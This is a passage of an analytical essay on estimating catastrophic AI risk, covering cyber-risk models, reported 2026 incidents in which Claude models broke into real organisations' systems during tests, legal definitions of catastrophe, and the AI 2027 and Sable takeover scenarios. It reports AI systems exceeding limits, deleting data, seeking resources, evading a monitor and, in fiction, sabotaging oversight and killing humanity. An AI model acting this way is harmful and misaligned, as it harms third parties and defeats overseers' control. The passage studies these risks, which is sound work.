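Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and reached similar medians, though with a lot of uncertainty. The results also look similar to the institute's, but the two models are based on different assumptions about AI and include different attackers, so neither result confirms the other.

An epidemic that killed 1.4 million people would be terrible, but it would kill less than 0.02% of humanity. To assess the risk of extinction, an analyst would have to work out how a pathogen could reach almost everyone, including people in remote places, despite quarantines and vaccines. Neither study does this, so although their results are good reasons to screen DNA orders, they don't do much to support any particular p(doom).

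### AI and cyberattacks

A group led by the non-profit SaferAI has made the most direct attempt to apply the reactor engineers' methods to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats risk as harm that results from a sequence of events. Analysts choose a set of scenarios, break each into steps, ask experts for the missing probabilities and combine the answers by computer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states.

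They object to the way AI companies usually manage risk, which is to test a model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards if it passes a threshold. Because nobody estimates the harm itself, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. The alternative is to estimate the expected yearly damage in each scenario:

damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

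Because these four factors multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in expected damage. If AI raised each factor by 50%, the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

The starting values assume that AI gives attackers no real help. Murray and colleagues took them from police and government data, security companies and past cases, and had an expert review each scenario. To add the effect of AI, they used two sets of hacking tasks that companies and researchers already use to test AI models. Experts estimated how each factor would change if an AI could solve a task of a given difficulty. The risk models can therefore produce new estimates as AI gets better at the tasks.

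Human experts did this for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their answers and made a second round of estimates.

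For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

A computer then drew a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible damage instead of a single figure. Each draw used only one expert's values because mixing experts could combine one's high estimate of the number of attackers with another's low estimate of what each attack would cost, producing a view that nobody held.

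In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Expected damage from amateur email fraud rose the most. The estimates were much higher still for an AI that could solve every task in both sets. No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the simulated experts, which predicted that AI of that time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and which also gave narrower ranges than the starting data. The narrower ranges removed some of the rare, very costly attacks and so lowered the average, which means at least part of the apparent benefit came from the method.

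The human experts' estimates had problems too. One expert apparently ignored the starting figure and gave a value for attacks with AI that was only a third of the value without it. The human and simulated experts mostly agreed about chances of success, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences also multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

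Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers to help experts find out where they disagree, as the breakdown of Carlsmith's estimate did. The results are in dollars and concern people who use AI to commit crimes, so they have little direct bearing on extinction.

### The 2026 incidents as precursors

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to report real failures that analysts can examine as precursors. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described how Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a fuller assessment, published on 9 September, added a fourth incident.

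In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. It was told it had no internet access, but an outside company had set up the tests wrongly, leaving the models online. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into several accounts but stopped once it concluded they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

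Anthropic doesn't estimate how close any of this came to a catastrophe. But its findings can be sorted the way the NRC sorts near misses at reactors, by which steps towards a larger disaster happened and which didn't.

| Possible step towards losing control of AI | In the four incidents |
|---|---|
| AI reaches the internet when it shouldn't | Yes, because of the faulty set-up |
| It breaks into real systems | Yes, in all four |
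| It carries on despite signs that the harm is real | Yes, to varying degrees |
| It seeks money or other resources | Mythos 5 tried, in order to complete its task |
| It pursues goals beyond its task | No evidence |
| It hides what it has done or evades oversight | No evidence |
| It coordinates with other AI systems | No evidence |

These break-ins differ from the catastrophe Carlsmith describes mainly in the steps that didn't happen. Mythos 5 couldn't open an email account without a phone number, so it tried to find some cryptocurrency to buy one with. This is a small example of an AI seeking resources as a means to an end, but the end was to complete the exercise it had been given.

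The third row is the most worrying. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought the models had been biased towards that belief. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

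AI failure analysis has a great advantage over reactor analysis because researchers can re-run a model many times, which nobody can do with a power cut at a nuclear plant. The re-runs give direct evidence about conditional probabilities, which the NRC has to calculate from a model of the plant. The research model's decision to stop was lucky, because it continued the attack in most of the re-runs. In a simulated version of a similar test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, improved on this by doing so about 30% of the time, though they acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

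Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the argument that nothing was real. This is a common-cause failure, because the same faulty argument misled both the model and the monitor meant to check it.

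Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. That is probably right, but isolation can't protect against an AI that needs the internet for its work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

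The incidents don't give a reliable failure rate. They involved seven test runs, and Anthropic found no others as serious when it searched 481 million transcripts. But most of those transcripts didn't involve a hacking task with accidental internet access, so they are weak evidence of how often a model in that position would misbehave. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

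The incidents are some evidence for Carlsmith's third step, because companies released models that behaved dangerously in untested conditions. They are weaker evidence for the fourth, which requires power-seeking and a trillion dollars of damage, and they hardly affect the fifth. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and prompt corrections, so how companies and governments respond may be more informative than the break-ins themselves.

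### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Failure analysts have to start by defining the unwanted outcome, and so do legislators. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

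The incident must also happen in one of three ways. The model can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore includes a rough threat model as well as a threshold, which is more than most p(doom) figures include.

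The law's threshold is far below existential catastrophe, so a company that reports a "catastrophic risk" under it isn't predicting human extinction. A billion dollars is a thousandth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth step, and 50 deaths is a tiny fraction of the 100,000 in the biological study. In the 2026 incidents, AI models carried out cyberattacks with little or no supervision, which is conduct the law covers, but none of the harm Anthropic describes comes near the threshold.

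Requiring a single incident makes the law easier to apply, because investigators can look for a particular event and count its victims. But it also leaves out slow disasters, such as the one in Critch and Tsimerman's first story, where machines gradually crowd people out until almost everyone has starved. There might never be one incident in that story that met the definition.

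## Where failure analysis itself misleads

The Reactor Safety Study's one in 20,000 and Carlsmith's 5% both came from reasoning that anyone can read, so there is good reason to take them more seriously than a hunch. But each figure is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it, and analysts who multiply probabilities seldom include the chance that they made a mistake.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

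Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A). Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, and you think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw. Even then you would expect no catastrophe, so you put the chance at one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The formula gives:

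0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw isn't harsh. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

The weak point is P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest part to estimate. Changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million would bring the answer to about two in a billion, close to the report's claim. So the formula gives a good reason to doubt the "one in a billion" figure, but not a reliable replacement for it.

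Doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone argues that AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone. You think the argument is as likely to be sound as not, and without it you would put the risk at 1%:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.455

The risk is now about 45%, which is half of what the argument claimed but still very high. A middling estimate such as Carlsmith's 5% could rise or fall, depending on what risk you would estimate if his argument failed.

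Ord and colleagues tested their idea on particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, on the grounds that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, apparently without harm. The analysis had around 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is more than a million times the two-in-a-billion bound.

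The safety argument had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. If such collisions often destroyed planets, only people on the lucky planets would be around to ask about the risk, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which still supported the original conclusion.

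A second, independent argument can help. When critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create black holes, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons for thinking it safe, with each later reason needed only if the earlier ones failed. The first was that such black holes should decay quickly. The last was that if they could swallow the Earth quickly, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

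Their paper gave no probability, but Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake.

### Chains with too many steps, or too few

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 1.6%. After Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, compared with 74% in prediction markets.

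Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and describes three mistakes that often cause it. People forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps. If Trump had already got through four stages, he would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was imagining in August. People also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 100% for fear of sounding overconfident. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of about 11%, whereas ten steps at 95% give about 60%, so an analyst who is a little too cautious at every step can make a likely outcome look unlikely.

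The name is unfair, because multiplying probabilities is correct if they are conditional and the list covers every route. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen now could be revived later. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. Someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used it all the time. Anyone who dislikes a low estimate should therefore say which step's probability is too low and why.

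Leaving out steps can make a disaster look too likely. Suppose someone argues that superintelligence will arrive (80%), that its goals will conflict with ours (80%) and that it will be able to kill everyone (80%). Multiplying these gives 51%. But the argument leaves out the chance that people notice the danger and prevent the catastrophe. If that chance is 75%, the total falls to 13%.

An alarmed analyst can also add up too many routes. Ten independent routes to extinction, each with a 5% chance, give a 40% chance that at least one happens. If the analyst chose 5% only because it was the smallest number that felt reasonable, most of the total comes from the length of the list.

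Experiments suggest that the way a list is drawn up affects people's estimates. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe a study in which students saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was the cause. Those who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Their estimate for "other" should have risen to 46.8% to cover the missing branches, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. Splitting one branch into two made people attribute about 30% more failures to the same problems.

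People listing routes to an AI catastrophe can't check their list against thousands of real breakdowns, as a mechanic can with the tree, so they rely mainly on other people's criticism to catch what they left out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is a good example. In the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because this would take the stealth of a top human expert.

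The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike crash does suggest that an AI with access to the right system might do severe damage with one bad change, before anyone had time to notice.

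### Guesses that look like measurements

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

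According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. Sixteen people who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 45%. The survey therefore couldn't show that the chance was "very low", however many people took it.

Five employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic asked them to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could make the risk look lower. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up AI research dramatically while people still chose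 its direction, so ruling out full automation wasn't enough.

DeepMind's safety case had a similar problem. One of its premises was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. The safety case labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI with human employees, which they called an intuitive analogy.

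Guesses do less harm when authors label them as guesses. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) model cyberattacks much as Murray and colleagues do, and state that the inputs are their own illustrative guesses. They estimate the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide at $500 billion, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A tenfold range in one input is too wide to justify an answer with three significant digits. They also acknowledge that they ignore correlations between the stages of an attack. They propose no numerical threshold for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin.

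Ranges can be falsely precise too. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, the ranges missed it 20% to 50% of the time. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did.

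### People who react to safeguards

Failure analysis can overstate how much a safeguard reduces risk if it ignores that people, unlike machine parts, may look for a way around it. Suppose attackers can get forbidden help from an AI model by tricking it, which works 20% of the time, or by stealing a copy, which works 15% of the time. A new safeguard cuts the success rate of tricks to 2%. An analyst who assumes that attackers will keep trying tricks will report a 90% reduction in risk. If the attackers switch to theft, their success rate falls only to 15%, a 25% reduction.

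Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company expects to keep meeting its recommendations against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, but can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". Safeguards can also make the companies that use them careless. DeepMind's reviewers described how staff who relied too heavily on AI might let other defences weaken, leaving gaps that a later model could exploit.

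Defenders also adapt, and an analysis that ignores this can be too gloomy. Someone who assumes that governments and companies will do nothing after the first serious AI disaster leaves out the recalls, new laws and bans that Carlsmith expects.

### Companies that assess themselves

AI companies mostly choose the danger thresholds for their own models, and the thresholds are hard to compare. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI defines its threshold for cyberattacks by what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind defines its own by how much extra harm to expect, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic put off choosing a threshold for cyberattacks, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, though it still tests its models for the ability to carry them out. A threshold might not have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed five months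 later, since their immediate cause was a badly configured test.

Anthropic's policy also lets the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for automating research. The company has an interest in the answer, because crossing a threshold can mean costly precautions or delays. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

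Outsiders see only some of the evidence. METR received documents the public didn't, but its agreement with Anthropic let the company veto publication of the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. The policy Anthropic adopted in February required an outside review only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic considered its own report "significantly redacted", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In April Anthropic also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request reviews. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust hadn't requested one for the August report.

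Even with full access, a model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do in ordinary use if it behaves better because it recognises signs of a test. METR (2026) raised this concern about another Anthropic report.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said Anthropic's original report alone would probably not have convinced it. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. That use came after the release, so it couldn't have helped Anthropic decide whether releasing the model was safe.

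*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concluded in January that there was no reliable way to confirm AI companies' safety claims. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The audits' usefulness will depend on whether the auditors can see the evidence and publish findings that a company dislikes.

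### Whether a flawed model is better than a bare number

Defenders of failure analysis can reply that people found most of these mistakes because somebody had written the reasoning down. METR could object to the lowest answer in Anthropic's survey and suggest adding "less than 1%". Kaufman changed his cryonics model after readers discussed it, removing steps he thought very likely to succeed. Hubinger gave no steps for his "more than 10%", so nobody could correct it in this way.

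This is a good reply as long as other people can examine the model and its authors are willing to change the answer. It fails if a company publishes the conclusion but keeps the evidence secret, or if the authors respond to every objection by adjusting another input until they get the old total back. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. That makes it harder for one group to steer the analysis towards the answer it wants.

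The correction also has to come in time. The Brookhaven collider ran for five years before anyone noticed the gap in its safety argument. Nothing happened, but if the collisions had been dangerous, they would have killed everyone before anyone could correct the argument.

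## When a scenario is analysis and when it is only a story

People can correct a risk model because its steps are written down, and they can correct some stories for much the same reason. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, reads like a thriller but includes numerical forecasts. To write it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text, and the others credit him with "the fun parts".

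The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By early 2027 its AI can do almost all of the company's coding, and China steals a copy. The AI speeds up the research that improves it, and by the end of the year it is far better than the best people at every intellectual task. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, so a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the race continues, and the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and builds AI that seems to do what people want.

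### What supports the plot, the date and the ending

The AI 2027 team chose the story's date before they built the timeline model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the date was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. By publication, his median had moved later, though the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years. Lifland did much of the work on the timeline forecast near the end, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecast therefore mostly explains the team's reasoning and didn't generate the plot.

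The scenario's forecast didn't fully match its plot. In the story, AI replaces programmers in early 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later said the original model's date for a "superhuman coder" was December 2028 and Lifland's own median was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the forecast, expected this step to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

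The model extrapolates a measurement by METR called the time horizon. This is the length of the coding tasks that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate, a 45% chance that each doubling would come faster than the last, and a 10% chance of slower growth. In the faster version, each doubling took 90% as long as the one before. In a simplified case where the first doubling takes six months, the total time for all later doublings is limited:

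6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after five years, however short it was at the start. At 99%, this would take 50 years. Lifland recalled choosing 0.9 because it seemed "roughly reasonable". He argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite. That is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards one day, but not to expect it in 2027 rather than 2045.

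The extinction ending has no comparable model behind it. Lifland has considered modeling whether AI's goals would go wrong, but doubts a model would be useful until someone can estimate how likely that is. He thinks a misaligned AI that had taken over would be less than 50% likely to kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put the chance near 50% when they published. Someone could accept every forecast about coding and still reject this ending, or accept the ending but expect it decades later. Pinker conflated the coding forecasts with the ending when he treated 2027 as the year of extinction.

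### The critique and the revisions

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) criticized in detail a model that is only about 300 lines of code. Much of the critique argues that the curve with ever-faster doublings is unjustified. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a blogger's trial of the code, with the probability of that curve set to about zero because the blogger already distrusted it. Lifland updated the model eleven days before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

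Lifland accepted some of them and changed the model again. He rejected the broader argument that forecasts like this have little value, and called his model the least bad one available. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but not a reason to rely on its date, because the least bad model may still be poor.

The team also found that it had overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In the original model, if AI doubled researchers' speed, software improved twice as fast from then on. But researchers make the easier discoveries first, so progress slows unless their speed keeps rising. A new model in December 2025 accounted for this, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts was about 2030, two years later than his median when the scenario came out.

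The forecasts then started moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. He put the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings:

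4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. These inputs are easier to argue about than the 0.9, although METR has struggled to measure uplift because programmers no longer want to work without AI. Kokotajlo was encouraged that this method, the time horizon and a method based on company revenue all gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

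### How the predictions fared

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first part of the story with what happened, and the August update did the same for the mid-2026 predictions.

| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company reaches $18 billion in annualised revenue in 2025 | About $20 billion |
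| Its valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its rivals are three to nine months behind | Zero to two months |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| The leading company can keep out major criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Not yet, in the project's judgement |

In February 2026 the project put overall progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the story's pace. The story has AI taking off during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the score depends on how the project combines its results. The median of the individual predictions was 84%, but the project thought the median gave too much weight to computing power. Coding time horizons were slightly ahead of the model's central path but a third behind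 the curve in the team's published graph, because the team had drawn that curve wrongly.

In April 2026, an outsider's *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and only four as behind. Most of the rest were just emerging or couldn't yet be tested. Some of the successes were easy. For example, the project admits that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when the scenario came out.

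By August, the project put the pace at 70% to 90%. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if that is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the story. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

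A single estimate caused most of this change, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Other people also moved their forecasts earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, says the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts that AI could take over within six to twelve months. But Mowshowitz presents many of these changes as responses to the METR report, so they don't independently confirm it.

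The scenario has done well at predicting how quickly AI would improve, the part many readers found hardest to believe. But none of the graded predictions tests whether an AI would try to take over, or whether it would kill everyone if it did.

### Why detail persuades

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

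The second event can't be more likely than the first, because relations are suspended in both:

P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

The conjunction fallacy is judging a longer story to be more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. An analyst might think a suspension of diplomatic relations is 40% likely after an invasion, and an invasion only 1% likely. The probability of both is then 0.4%, but the 40% comes to mind first and can pull the estimate up. Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students ranked "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" as less likely than a version which added that he did it to stop the man talking to the police.

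This is a reason not to judge *AI 2027* by how convincing it feels. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a 10% or 20% chance. If those goals are 20% likely, and an AI that has them and takes over is 50% likely to kill everyone, the chance of both is only 10% even if a takeover is certain. Extinction could still be likely even though this detailed path isn't, because an AI with other goals might also kill everyone.

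Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* uses the Polish experiment to warn against futurists who produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories", though he later co-wrote such a history.

### The case for telling stories

The experiment can also support the use of stories. No analyst saw both questions, and those who read only about the suspension may never have thought of Poland. Their 0.14% estimate may have been too low, in which case the story reminded the other group of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

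Harford gives an example from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenario planning, the practice of preparing for several futures. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second, but they hadn't seriously considered what kind of machine would supply it in the 1980s and 1990s. Much of it came from laptops and games consoles. Harford thinks they should have "hired a science-fiction writer". Even a story about the wrong machines would have made the planners ask whether customers would still want mainframes.

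Numbers can leave a similar gap in a forecast about AI. A government that knew the correct date for automated coding still wouldn't know whether to expect one dominant company or five equal ones, and those situations call for different laws. Authors who write out the events also have to face difficulties that can stay hidden in a summary. Lifland's team tried to write an ending in which humanity survives without needing much luck, and couldn't find one that seemed realistic. That shows where they think the difficulty lies, but other writers might find a path they missed.

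A story made up only of likely events would also mislead. Suppose that each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. In any given month the safest prediction is that nothing extraordinary happens, but over two years the chance of at least one such event is:

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

A believable two-year scenario should often contain an event that sounds far-fetched. In Lifland's view, *AI 2027* may include too few such events, partly because each one gives critics an easy target.

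### The parable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book makes a far stronger claim than *AI 2027*. *Book Review* explains the title as meaning that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques under anything like present conditions. The reviewer agrees if "probably" is added. Even people who are very worried about AI disagree widely. Lifland, for example, puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at less than 50%.

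The middle part of the book is a story called "One Extinction Scenario". In it, a company named Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable, according to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes how Sable tries many ways of gaining power and eventually releases a highly contagious virus that at first seems mild. Sable can do things that today's best models can't, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that such details were changed for a video version so that Sable would resemble current systems.

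In the *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that this story "isn't a prediction" and that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few choices. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it. This logic is sound, since almost anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner, even though nobody can predict the moves. But people know this about grandmasters from thousands of games, while the claim that almost every path from superintelligence ends in extinction needs an argument. One story can't provide that argument, and neither can the alternative paths within it, because Yudkowsky and Soares decided where those would lead.

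That argument has to come from the rest of the book, where parable and reasoning are harder to separate. Barnett and colleagues complain that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and that the theoretical arguments are vague. Lawfare's review identifies three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Sable's story assumes answers to all three. It can help readers picture what the authors fear, but anyone convinced by it should still check where the book supports each answer.

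### What makes a scenario usable

*AI 2027* is easier to use than Sable's story, partly because it branches at the committee's vote on whether to slow down. Readers can see which decision the authors think matters and argue about whether a few months' delay would be enough. Lifland says the better ending needed luck, and that its characters couldn't have been confident their AI was safe.

It also helps to know which assumptions the plot depends on. The scenario follows a single leading company, and its misaligned AI stays inside that company because it expects to gain control of the government from there. Lifland accepts that close competition would change several things. It might make an escaped AI easier to detect, but it might also push each company to take more risks. The leading companies are now at most a couple of months apart, so readers know to reconsider the parts of the story that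 depend on a single leader.

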